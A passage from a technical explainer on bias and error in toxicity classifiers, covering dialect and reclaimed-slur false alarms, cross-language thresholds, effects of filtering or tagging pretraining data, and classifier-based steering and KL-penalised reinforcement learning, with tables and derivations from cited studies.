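The size of the effect also depends on which texts are tested. Perspective's scores correlated with AAE at 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labelled datasets, but at only 0.06 in a random sample of tweets. The labelled datasets contain far more abuse and swearing than ordinary tweets do, so their correlations probably overstate how strongly dialect affects scores in everyday use.

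### What raters do when they know the dialect

Sap and colleagues also tested whether knowing a tweet's dialect changes how people label it. Separate groups of crowd-workers rated a sample of 1,351 tweets. The control group saw only the text. A second group also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, and a third saw the author's likely race. The table shows how often each group answered "yes" when asked whether an AAE tweet was offensive.

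| Information shown | Offensive to you | Could offend anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Likely race of author | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Both kinds of information made raters significantly less likely to say that a tweet could offend someone. Only the information about race had a statistically significant effect on whether raters said a tweet offended them personally.

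However, the instructions also told the second and third groups that certain words are usually harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. Some raters may simply have followed this guidance, and others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three-quarters of the raters were white, and the study didn't separately collect AAE speakers' judgments of which tweets were harmless. The experiment is good evidence that labels depend on what raters know about the speaker, but it doesn't show how many of the original labels were wrong.

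Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found a similar pattern in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets. They applied the classifiers to tweets by users whose language was strongly associated with either Black or white neighbourhoods. The classifiers had 11 negative labels in total, such as "hate" and "sexism", and gave nine of them 1.1 to 2.7 times as often to tweets from the Black-associated group as to tweets from the white-associated group.

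Nobody had labelled these tweets for abuse, so some of the gap could reflect real differences in what people wrote. To check this, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same offensive word. Most of the gaps shrank and a few reversed, but many remained. This supports the findings of Sap and colleagues, though the studies are not fully independent because they share datasets and a method of estimating dialect.

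Recruiting expert raters may not solve the problem. Feminist and anti-racist activists labelled one of the five datasets, but the classifier trained on it still classified tweets in the first group as sexist about twice as often.

### Reclaimed slurs, quoted abuse and friendly swearing

Some words are abusive from one speaker and friendly from another. Black Americans often use the form of the n-word that ends in "-a" without hostility, and many gay people call themselves queer. A classifier whose only input is the text gives the same sentence the same score whoever says it.

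One slur can account for much of the correlation between a dialect and a particular label. In the larger dataset that Sap and colleagues studied, the slur's "-a" form and its plural were the strongest predictors of the label "hateful". When they left out tweets containing either word, the correlation between AAE and "hateful" fell from 0.14 to 0.05. But the correlation between AAE and "abusive" rose slightly, from 0.35 to 0.38, so a special rule for this slur would not remove most of the dialect error.

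Such a rule would also be hard to write. Davidson and colleagues found the "-a" form in 2.25% of tweets by users whose language was associated with Black neighbourhoods and in 0.15% of tweets by the other group. They ask what a moderator should do when a white user uses it with a Black user. The answer could depend on whether the two are friends.

Replies that quote abuse to condemn it cause a similar problem, because they repeat the hostile words. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which Perspective labelled such counterspeech hateful. HateCheck's harmless cases include such replies, but they are short and formulaic. A developer should add longer examples of quoted abuse, such as a victim's account of what someone shouted at them or a news report that quotes a politician's insult.

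Friendly or emphatic swearing also raises scores. Detoxify's documentation warns that the classifier scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". These flags are false alarms if toxicity means only hostility, but a developer who wants to keep all swearing out of a children's product may accept them.

### Differences between languages

Perspective can score text too high in one language and too low in another. Nogara and colleagues found that it gave German text higher scores than the same text in English. In Hindi, its scores could be far too low. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study by Ghosh and colleagues (2021) in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97.

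A single threshold for all three languages would therefore produce extra false alarms in German and extra misses in Hindi. One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each language. The developer collects several hundred texts in each that native speakers have judged harmless, and finds the threshold at which the classifier flags, say, 1% of them. This equalises the false alarm rates, but the developer must also check recall on toxic texts in each language, because no threshold will separate abusive Hindi words from ordinary ones if they score about the same.

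The direction of the error also depends on the classifier. Perspective underrated the toxicity of that Hindi insult, but the multilingual model that Röttger and colleagues tested flagged too much harmless text in Hindi. A developer who changes classifiers therefore needs new thresholds.

### Guard models and LLM judges

Newer systems still make these errors, but less often. Fasching and Lelkes found that some systems gave high hate scores to praise for the alt-right or praise that contained a slur. One of the judges that Wang and Song tested wrongly flagged some replies that quoted hate to challenge it.

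Profanity remains a strong cue for smaller language models. In *Profanity as a cue*, a March 2026 paper published without peer review, Ye, Song and colleagues tested whether Perspective, four open language models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and the guard model Llama Guard 3 could tell which HateCheck texts were hateful. Masking the swear words in harmless texts sharply raised accuracy for most systems, often to nearly 100%. Adding a swear word to the end of harmless texts greatly reduced accuracy, and the larger models tended to have bigger drops.

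The second result is weaker evidence than the first. Adding an expletive after a sentence about a minority group can make the sentence sound hostile, so some of the new flags may have been reasonable.

Llama Guard 3 did best on harmless texts with swearing and was the most accurate after Ye and colleagues added swear words. They attribute this to its safety training. Asking the general-purpose models to reason before answering lowered their accuracy on harmless swearing, but the prompt told them to check for profanity first, which may have drawn their attention to it.

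None of these three studies varied the dialect of the texts, so they don't show how much guard models and LLM judges make the same dialect error as older classifiers. High accuracy on HateCheck doesn't rule out the error, because its cases are mostly in standard English. Developers can test for it with pairs of sentences that mean the same thing in two dialects, such as the pair about seeing someone yesterday. People who speak the dialect should write or check the pairs, since a clumsy imitation could change the meaning.

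### Remedies and their side effects

Some training methods try to stop a classifier from relying on superficial cues. They typically first train a simple model that sees only the cue, such as whether a comment contains a swear word. They then train the main classifier to give less weight to examples that the simple model gets right, so that it has to rely on other features. Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, tested such methods and found that they left much of the error related to dialect in place.

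There are two likely reasons. A dialect consists of many small features of spelling, grammar and vocabulary, so it is harder to isolate than a list of words. The labels may also be wrong. If raters labeled harmless AAE tweets as offensive, a classifier that stops relying on swear words will still learn to reproduce those labels from other features of the text.

Relabelling fixes wrong labels directly, but it is expensive. A developer can reduce the cost by first checking the texts whose labels are most suspect. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, grouped tweets by topic and found that some topics were disproportionately associated with African American English (AAE) and also disproportionately labelled abusive. Raters who know the dialect could start with the tweets on those topics.

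Zhou and colleagues automated the relabelling instead. They used a language model to rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English, then corrected the original labels using a classifier's output on the rewritten versions. This weakened the link between dialect and toxicity. However, the rewrite can remove a real insult along with the dialect, making the new label wrong.

Information about the speaker and the conversation could help a classifier recognise reclaimed slurs and counterspeech. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that future classifiers accept such context and report when it is missing, but they warn that this means collecting more personal data about people who are already vulnerable. Text written by a language model also has no human author whose identity could settle whether a slur is reclaimed.

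A related approach is to tell an LLM judge whose reaction to predict. In *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling*, Atil, Passonneau and Mehrabi (2026) asked eight language models to judge posts from the viewpoint of, for example, a Black woman or an Asian man. They compared the answers with labels from raters of the same race and gender. Naming a persona improved accuracy for most groups but reduced it for Hispanic women. Models tended to call fewer posts offensive when given a persona, while Hispanic women had labelled 65% of the posts they rated offensive, the highest share of any group.

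Reducing false alarms can cause a classifier to miss more toxic texts. If a change lowers scores for harmless and toxic texts alike, some toxic texts will fall below the threshold. Ye and colleagues saw this when they masked swear words. False alarms on harmless texts fell, but every system became less accurate on hateful texts that had contained swearing, and Perspective's accuracy fell the most.

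Lowering the scores for one group's comments has the same effect unless the classifier can separate toxic from harmless comments about that group. It can in the twelve-comment example, so subtracting 0.3 from every score in the second row removes both false alarms at a threshold of 0.5 and causes no misses. But suppose the data also include a polite sentence implying that the group doesn't belong in the country, and it scores 0.70. The subtraction lowers its score to 0.40, and the classifier misses it. Implicitly toxic sentences like this one contain no openly hostile words, so the group's name may be the main reason they score high.

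When Dixon and colleagues rebalanced their training data, misses on the template sentences did not become more uneven between terms. But the toxic templates they give as examples are openly hostile ("I hate all [term]"), so the classifier could recognise them without relying on the term. To find out whether a fix has increased misses, a developer should also test the classifier on implicitly toxic texts about the same groups, and compare false alarms and misses for each group before and after the change.

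## Filtering training data with a classifier

When a developer filters training data with a toxicity classifier, the classifier's errors affect what the language model learns. The classifier removes some harmless documents that the model could have learned from and leaves some toxic ones in. Moderators can restore a comment they removed by mistake, but a developer who removed the wrong documents has to train the model again to correct the mistake.

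Even with the same classifier and cut-off, a filter can remove very different amounts of text. Welbl and colleagues found that about 0.6% of C4 scored 0.5 or more on Perspective. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, 2023) removed 24% of C4 with a cut-off of 0.5. Their version included pages that the original C4 excludes for containing words from a "bad words" list. That probably explains part of the forty-fold difference, but the two teams may also have scored the documents differently.

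The share of documents a filter removes can also understate the share of text it removes. In the Hindi corpus that *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) describes, 0.6% of documents exceeded the toxicity cut-off. These documents were almost three times as long as the others on average, so they held 1.7% of the text.

Long documents are also hard to score. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) split their corpus into 2,000-token passages before scoring, because a score for a whole document can be wrong for its parts. They understood Perspective to accept about 4,000 tokens. If it read only the first 501 characters, as Hartmann and colleagues report, each score reflected about a twentieth of the passage.

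### What filtering did to a 1.4-billion-parameter model

Welbl and colleagues trained one model on all of C4 and three more on filtered versions. They also trained a model with 417 million parameters on all of C4, which gives a rough idea of how much each filter lowers model quality.

| Model | Documents kept | Probability of toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Probability of toxicity, toxic prompts | Loss, low-scoring documents | Loss, high-scoring documents | LAMBADA accuracy |
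|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion, unfiltered | 100% | 0.44 | 0.87 | 2.30 | 2.62 | 50.1% |
| Cut-off 0.2 | 85% | 0.28 | 0.63 | 2.33 | 3.16 | 48.5% |
| Cut-off 0.1 | 57% | 0.20 | 0.56 | 2.32 | 3.28 | 43.9% |
| Cut-off 0.05 | 22% | 0.17 | 0.41 | 2.47 | 3.52 | 34.9% |
| 417 million, unfiltered | 100% | – | – | 2.55 | 2.91 | 41.9% |

Loss is the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. Documents count as low-scoring if they score below 0.1 on Perspective and high-scoring if they score at least 0.5. LAMBADA tests whether a model can use a long passage to predict its last word.

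The mildest filter brought most of the benefit. It removed 15% of the documents and reduced the probability of toxicity on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.28. Lowering the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.05 removed another 35% of the corpus but only reduced the probability from 0.20 to 0.17.

Most of the removed text wasn't toxic even by Perspective's scores. Since only 0.6% of C4 scored 0.5 or more, at least 96% of what the mildest filter removed scored below 0.5. Welbl and colleagues point out that moderators would normally use a cut-off between 0.7 and 0.9, and that Jigsaw focused its work on reducing bias on the higher scores. A developer who uses a low cut-off may therefore get little benefit from that work.

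The strictest filter reduced quality about as much as shrinking the model to 417 million parameters did, and on LAMBADA it reduced quality more. Some of this loss could come simply from training on less varied text. Training another model on a random 22% of C4 would have shown how much did. But human raters gave short samples from the filtered and unfiltered models almost the same marks for grammar, comprehensibility and consistency.

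Human raters also confirmed that the models had become less toxic. At least three people judged each of 300 continuations per model, and their average toxicity rating fell broadly in line with Perspective's scores.

However, the high scores became less reliable. After strong detoxification, which combined filtered training data with other methods, raters judged most continuations that scored above 0.75 to be harmless. A description of a beer with "a hint of spiciness" scored 0.90. This is expected, because a classifier's precision falls as toxic text becomes rarer. The evidence is weakest for the combination of all three methods, which left raters only three continuations that scored that high.

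As the filter became stricter, a growing share of the continuations flagged as toxic (those scoring above 0.5) contained group names. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's flagged continuations, compared with 30.2% for the model with the strictest filter. One of the researchers read 50 such continuations and judged 34% to be toxic, 32% to be false alarms and the rest to be unclear.

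Filtering also made the model worse at predicting text about and by minority groups. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors about equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised the loss more for female actors. Among the ethnic groups tested, the loss rose most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

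On tweets, the loss rose more for African American English (AAE) than for white-aligned English. AAE started with a higher loss (5.53 compared with 4.77), probably because only 0.07% of C4 documents are in AAE. Perspective scored 27.9% of the AAE tweets and 15.4% of the white-aligned tweets above 0.5, so a filter based on it would tend to remove a larger share of the already scarce AAE text.

### Why a small rise in loss can hide a large harm

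A very small rise in loss on text about each group does not necessarily mean that filtering did little harm. Welbl and colleagues show why, using a filter on a model's output.

Suppose the model writes a document, and a classifier checks it. The developer always accepts a document that the classifier passes, and accepts a flagged one with a small probability ε. Otherwise the model writes another, until the developer accepts one. If *p*(*x*) is the probability that the original model writes document *x*, the filtered model writes it with probability

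*p′*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)*c*(*x*) / *Z*,

where *c*(*x*) is the chance of accepting *x* (either 1 or ε) and *Z* is the average chance of accepting a document. Because *c*(*x*) is at least ε and *Z* is at most 1, *p′*(*x*) is at least ε*p*(*x*). Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens in the document, *n*, shows that the loss per token can rise by at most

−ln(ε) / *n*.

Suppose the classifier wrongly flags every document about female actors, and these documents make up 5% of what the model writes. If ε is one in a hundred million, their share falls to about one in two billion, so the model has effectively stopped writing about them. But −ln(ε) is only 18.4, so for documents of 1,000 tokens the loss rises by at most 0.018 per token. The strictest training filter raised the loss on low-scoring documents by 0.17, more than nine times as much.

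The rise is small because the penalty applies only once per document. Given the opening of an article about an actress, the model predicts the rest as well as before, but it almost never produces such an article on its own.

The bound strictly applies only to filters on a model's output. Welbl and colleagues argue that training filters have a similar weakness, because training a new model on the accepted output of a perfect model would be equivalent to training it on filtered data. Real training is less exact, so the argument is a reason for caution but not a proof. A large rise in loss on text about a group is good evidence of harm, but a small rise does not show that the model still writes about the group. Developers can check that by counting how often it does.

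### How detoxified models handle African American English

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, looked at both prediction and writing. They applied four methods to GPT-2 medium, with labels from Civil Comments. Two of them, PPLM and picking the least toxic of several continuations (ten here), are steering methods that Welbl and colleagues also used. The other two were DAPT, which trains the model further on comments labelled harmless, and GeDi, which uses a second, smaller language model to adjust the probability of each next token.

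DAPT is the closest of these methods to filtering training data. None of them removes documents from the original training data, so the study is indirect evidence about the effects of filtering.

The researchers measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, on harmless tweets. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on white-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities, such as "gay" or "Muslim". Loss therefore rose by 0.74 and 1.46 per token, respectively.

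Stronger detoxification widened the gap between dialects. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on white-aligned English. As the researchers strengthened GeDi, the ratio rose to almost 400. Some of the general rise in perplexity probably came from training on comments and testing on tweets. But the gap may be larger than measured, because the researchers used Perspective to select the harmless tweets, which excluded harmless AAE tweets that Perspective wrongly flags.

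Xu and colleagues then gave the models the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect, and three crowd-workers compared each continuation with one from the original GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but their continuations were worse in topic, fluency and style when the prompt was in AAE. Crowd-workers chose GeDi's continuation as the more on-topic one only half as often for AAE prompts as for white-aligned ones. A user who writes in AAE would therefore get worse answers from a model that looks safer on average.

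### The case for keeping some toxic text

A model that has seen little toxic text may also be bad at recognising it. Longpre and colleagues pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on C4 filtered with Perspective, then fine-tuned and tested them on a range of tasks. The table shows the average change in question-answering performance relative to a model pretrained on unfiltered C4.

| Documents removed | Share of documents kept | Change in question answering |
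|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Score below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7% |

The most heavily filtered models produced the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxicity. The last row of the table shows an inverse filter, which removes the *least* toxic documents. Training with this filter gave the best results on every toxicity identification dataset, so a developer who wants to fine-tune a language model into a moderation classifier should be wary of filtering its training data.

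Longpre and colleagues caution that the drop in question answering may come from having less data. But the inverse filter removed 8% of the documents and performance improved, so the kind of text removed seems to matter too. Books may be part of the reason, as they scored high on both toxicity and text quality, so a filter that removes a novel for its swearing also removes a lot of well-written prose.

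*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tests filtering with a control for the amount of data, and its results favour filtering. The study used small models and a small corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Dropping those sentences significantly reduced the models' social bias and slightly harmed performance. Dropping the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance about as much but did not reduce bias as much, so in this study the performance loss came from having less text, and the reduction in bias came from removing toxic text.

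In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for keeping toxic text in the training data. They suggest that a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity with some of the same internal features as unrelated ideas, so suppressing toxicity also damages the model's representation of those ideas. Training on more toxic examples would separate the features and make toxicity easier to suppress afterwards.

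To test this, they trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up 0% to 25% of the data. They then tried to detoxify each model. One method, steering, shifts the model's activations away from toxicity as it generates text. Another, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model on pairs of answers so that it favours the better one. The table gives average Perspective scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

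| Training data | Detoxification | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| C4 only | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| C4 only | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| C4 only | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
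| 10% 4chan | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without detoxification, the model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the model trained only on C4. After weak steering or DPO, it was less toxic, at almost the same loss. The advantage was less consistent with heavier steering. At a loss of about 2.85, the 4chan model did much better on ToxiGen prompts but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts. The toxic data helped little with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. With steering, the benefit shrank once 4chan exceeded 10% of the training data.

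Li and colleagues overstate their result when they call it a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic data. They chose toxic text by its source, so their experiment doesn't test a filter that makes a classifier's mistakes. They also graded the models with Perspective, which often misses implicit toxicity. If the models learned coded insults from 4chan, the scores could understate how toxic their output is. Finally, anyone who gets the model before detoxification gets the more toxic version.

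A broader argument against filtering applies to any kind of unwanted text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies models trained with a lot of computing power and limited data, and points out that filtering removes data while larger models need more of it. Each harmless text removed by mistake therefore matters more as usable text runs short. But this argument concerns general performance, and a developer may accept a small loss there for less abusive output.

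### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

Developers who published their methods in 2025 and 2026 still filtered for toxicity, but removed much less data than Welbl and colleagues had. *Apertus* (2025) trained a separate classifier for each language in the data for its open multilingual models, and dropped the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each language.

Dropping a fixed share of each language's documents avoids relying on toxicity scores that aren't comparable across languages. But the filter removes 5% of documents regardless of how many are toxic. If 1% of the documents in a language are toxic, at least four in five of the dropped documents are non-toxic.

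*Raising Bars, Not Parameters* also trained its own classifiers. It moved the 498,892 documents with a toxicity score of 4 or more into a separate subset for later research instead of discarding them. This takes little extra work and makes the filter's errors easier to study. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), a detoxification study, includes a filter that replaces training examples scoring above 0.25 on Detoxify. It also uses Detoxify to evaluate the result, which favours that filter.

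Developers also have a practical reason to move away from Perspective, because from 2027 nobody will be able to use it to score new text. A developer who adds documents to a corpus filtered with Perspective will then have to use a different filter on the new documents or rescore the whole corpus. These open projects may not be typical, since many of the best-known developers reveal little about their training data.

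Newer filters still remove a lot of harmless text about minority groups. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested two word-list filters and two trained classifiers on sentences from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters flagged.

That figure doesn't measure the share of false alarms across a whole corpus, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students may also have accepted some toxic text because removing it seemed worse. The figure still suggests that developers should read what a filter removes before they train on the rest.

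A list of sexual words produced the clearest difference between groups. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the list matched 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. These rates exclude sentences that no filter flagged, so they aren't the share of all text about transgender people that a developer would lose. For sentences mentioning Central Americans, the same list matched 99.3%, while the two trained classifiers flagged 8.1% and 0.4%, so the choice of filter can determine whether most of these sentences are removed.

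### Dropping, tagging and human review

Instead of dropping documents that a classifier flags as toxic, a developer can keep them and tag them as toxic. People can also review the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless document, dropping removes it from the training data, tagging keeps it with the wrong label, and reviewers can restore it.

| Option | After a false alarm | After a miss | Main cost |
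|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping | The model loses harmless text | The model learns from toxic text | Less data, and often a weaker ability to recognise toxicity |
| Tagging | The model learns to link harmless text with the toxic tag | The toxic text has no warning, or a tag calling it harmless | The tag can also be used to request toxic text |
| Human review | Reviewers can restore the text | The text stays unless reviewers also sample unflagged documents | Time, and exposure to abuse |

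Prabhumoye and colleagues tested tagging on models with 357 million to 8.3 billion parameters. In their more successful version, they put an instruction such as "This is a toxic post" before most passages that Perspective scored 0.5 or higher, and a matching non-toxic instruction before most passages that scored below 0.1. They left the passages in between untagged to avoid labelling the most uncertain cases. When using the model, they put the non-toxic instruction before each prompt.

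This reduced the probability of toxicity by an average of 61% across four smaller models. Replacing the toxic passages with harmless ones reduced it by 17%. Accuracy on general language tasks stayed about the same with either method.

Without the instruction in the prompt, the improvement from tagging was 54 percentage points smaller, which would make tagging less effective than filtering. A user who can edit the whole prompt could remove the instruction or ask for toxic text instead. Li and colleagues also tried this kind of tagging, with mixed results. The average score fell from 41.4 to 19.0 on ToxiGen prompts but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts.

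Tagging documents instead of removing them keeps harmless text about minority groups in the training data, but it doesn't remove the classifier's bias. If Perspective wrongly flags many documents containing the word "gay", the model may learn to leave the word out of non-toxic text. A developer should check whether the model still writes about each group when prompted for non-toxic text.

Replacing the removed text may also matter. When Prabhumoye and colleagues removed the 2.5% of documents that scored above 0.5 without replacing them, the model became 8% worse at detecting social bias. When they replaced toxic passages with harmless ones, bias detection improved by 2.5%. They also switched from whole documents to passages, so the replacement may not explain all of the difference.

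Developers can also remove parts of a document instead of the whole. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filtered individual tokens to make a model worse at medicine. This reduced the model's medical ability as much as filtering whole documents did, with less harm to its other abilities. With this method, developers might be able to keep the rest of a novel that contains one abusive passage. But the result may not carry over to toxicity, because medical terms are easier to locate than insinuation, which can depend on a whole paragraph.

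Rewriting toxic sentences is another way to keep their content. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, researchers used a language model to rewrite the toxic sentences and discarded only the 0.42% that it couldn't fix. Performance improved slightly, but bias fell much less than when they dropped the toxic sentences. The researchers suspect that the rewriting model introduced its own style and biases.

Human review is the most direct way to deal with false alarms, but nobody can read every flagged document in a large corpus. A second classifier can reduce the work. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering out dangerous knowledge, first flagged documents with a list of terms and then had a classifier restore some of them. In the last stage of training, this reduced removals from 9.36% to 4.96% of documents. A second toxicity classifier should be trained on different data from the first, or it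 may repeat the same mistakes.

Reviewers can then focus on the groups that the classifier is most likely to misjudge. A developer could sample 200 flagged documents that mention each group and 200 that mention none, and ask reviewers whether to remove each one. If reviewers would keep 88% of the documents that mention a group, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a large difference between groups. The developer could then use a higher cut-off for documents that mention the groups with the most false alarms, or restore those documents after further review.

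Reviewers could use the questions that Stranisci and colleagues asked annotators: whether they would remove the text, what harm could follow from keeping it, and what harm could follow from removing it. To answer the last question, reviewers have to consider what a model would lose, which they don't have to do when assigning a toxicity label. The study's two annotators gave the same answer 85% of the time, so each document needs more than one reviewer. Reviewers should also read some documents just below the cut-off, because raising the cut-off for a group could let through implicit hostility towards that group.

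## Using the classifier's score to steer or reward a model

A developer can use a toxicity classifier's score to pick among a model's finished texts, to steer its choice of each token, or to reward it during training. Each method pushes harder for low scores than the one before, and the harder a method pushes, the more the output depends on which texts the classifier scores wrongly.

To compare the methods, suppose that a model's outputs fall into four kinds.

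| Kind of output | Share of outputs | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, scored correctly | 85% | 0.05 |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | 5% | 0.7 |
| Openly toxic | 8% | 0.9 |
| Implicitly toxic | 2% | 0.05 |

One output in ten is toxic. The classifier gives the implicitly toxic outputs the same low score as ordinary harmless text.

### Picking the lowest-scoring output

The gentlest method is to sample several outputs and keep the one with the lowest score. Welbl and colleagues sampled up to four. If the invented model writes four outputs for each prompt, at least one scores 0.05 in 99.97% of cases. Two in 87 outputs with that score are implicitly toxic, so true toxicity falls from 10% to 2.3%. The share of wrongly flagged harmless text also falls, from 5% to about 0.02%, because such text is kept only if all four samples score at least 0.7.

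Results on real prompts will be worse, since some prompts lead to toxic text almost every time. Generating four outputs takes about four times as much computation as generating one. But the method only returns text that the original model could have written, so a small number of samples can't change the output much. With hundreds of samples, the choice depends on tiny differences between low scores, such as 0.02 and 0.01, which give almost no information about toxicity.

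### Steering the choice of each token

PPLM shifts the language model's activations towards lower predicted toxicity while the model is generating text. It recalculates the shift for every token, which is slow.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, steered with two extra language models instead of a classifier. They fine-tuned an "expert" on about 1.4 million online comments that no rater had found toxic, and an "anti-expert" on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the raters had found toxic. If *P* is the original model's probability for a token, and *P*⁺ and *P*⁻ are the expert's and the anti-expert's, the new probability is proportional to

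*P* × (*P*⁺ / *P*⁻)^α,

where α sets the strength of the steering. Liu and colleagues used α = 2.

One of their examples is the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". Suppose the next word can only be "her" or "his", and the original model gives "her" a probability of 60%, the expert 40% and the anti-expert 80%. "Her" then gets 0.6 × (0.4/0.8)² = 0.15, and "his" gets 0.4 × (0.6/0.2)² = 3.6. Once these are scaled to add up to 1, "her" has a probability of 4%, down from 60%. Neither word is toxic, so a list of banned words would not have helped.

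In DExperts, the ratio of the expert model's probability to the anti-expert's serves as a toxicity classifier, and it depends on the same kind of human labels. If raters labelled too many harmless comments in African American English as toxic, DExperts will steer the model away from that dialect too.

The table compares steering methods on GPT-2, with toxicity scores from Perspective. Perplexity here measures how unpredictable the output is to a larger model, and higher values usually mean less fluent text.

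| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Probability of toxicity | Perplexity of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.6 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 |

PPLM hardly changed the toxicity scores, though Liu and colleagues tested it on only 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts because it was slow. DExperts lowered the scores most and reduced fluency much less than GeDi did.

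Human ratings confirm the improvement. Liu and colleagues showed crowd-workers 240 pairs of continuations, each with one from DExperts and one from unsteered GPT-2. The raters chose DExperts as less toxic 10% more often than they chose GPT-2, and found the two equally fluent.

This gain looks small next to the fall from 0.520 to 0.128 because the raters compared single continuations, while those scores are for the worst of 25. The share of single continuations that Perspective flags falls from roughly 2.9% to 0.5%, so most pairs probably contained nothing it flags, and a large difference was unlikely.

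DExperts also needs little data. Trained on about 650 toxic comments, it reduced toxicity scores to roughly GeDi's level. A developer could therefore have their own raters label comments according to the developer's definition of toxicity, then train an anti-expert on those comments.

Many older steering methods are hard to apply to newer models. According to *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026), all but two of its comparison methods were heavily engineered for GPT-2. With the other two, RAD and SASA, stronger steering lowers toxicity but raises perplexity.

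### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights so that texts with low toxicity scores become more probable. In the simplest version, the model writes a batch of texts, and the size of each adjustment depends on how far a text's reward is above or below the average.

A model rewarded only for a low toxicity score would do best by writing only the lowest-scoring text, whatever it was. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) explain that developers often add a KL penalty to keep the output fluent and varied. The penalty grows as the new model's probabilities move away from the original model's.

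Suppose the original model writes text *x* with probability *p*(*x*), the new model writes it with probability *p′*(*x*), and the classifier gives it the score *s*(*x*). Training tries to maximise

Σ *p′*(*x*) [−*s*(*x*) − β ln(*p′*(*x*) / *p*(*x*))].

The sum runs over all possible texts, and β is the strength of the penalty. If we divide by β and write *k* for 1/β, we can move the score inside the logarithm:

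−Σ *p′*(*x*) ln[*p′*(*x*) / (*p*(*x*)e^(−*ks*(*x*)))].

The terms *p*(*x*)e^(−*ks*(*x*)) don't add up to 1, so we divide them by their sum, *Z*, to get a probability distribution *q*(*x*). The expression then equals ln *Z* minus the KL divergence between *p′* and *q*. Training can't change *Z*, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The best possible new model is therefore *q* itself:

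*p′*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)e^(−*ks*(*x*)) / *Z*.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for any reward. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as a form of Bayes' rule, where the original model supplies the prior probabilities and the reward acts as the evidence that updates them.

The table applies the formula to the invented model with *k* = 5.

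| Kind of output | Score | Share before | Multiplier e^(−5*s*) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, scored correctly | 0.05 | 85% | 0.779 | 97.4% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | 0.7 | 5% | 0.030 | 0.2% |
| Openly toxic | 0.9 | 8% | 0.011 | 0.1% |
| Implicitly toxic | 0.05 | 2% | 0.779 | 2.3% |

True toxicity falls from 10% to 2.4%. But about 95% of the remaining toxic text is implicit, up from 20%, so the classifier now misses nearly all of it.

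The formula makes the model almost stop producing any harmless text that the classifier wrongly gives a high toxicity score. If most of that text mentions gay people or is written in African American English, the model will rarely produce text of either kind.

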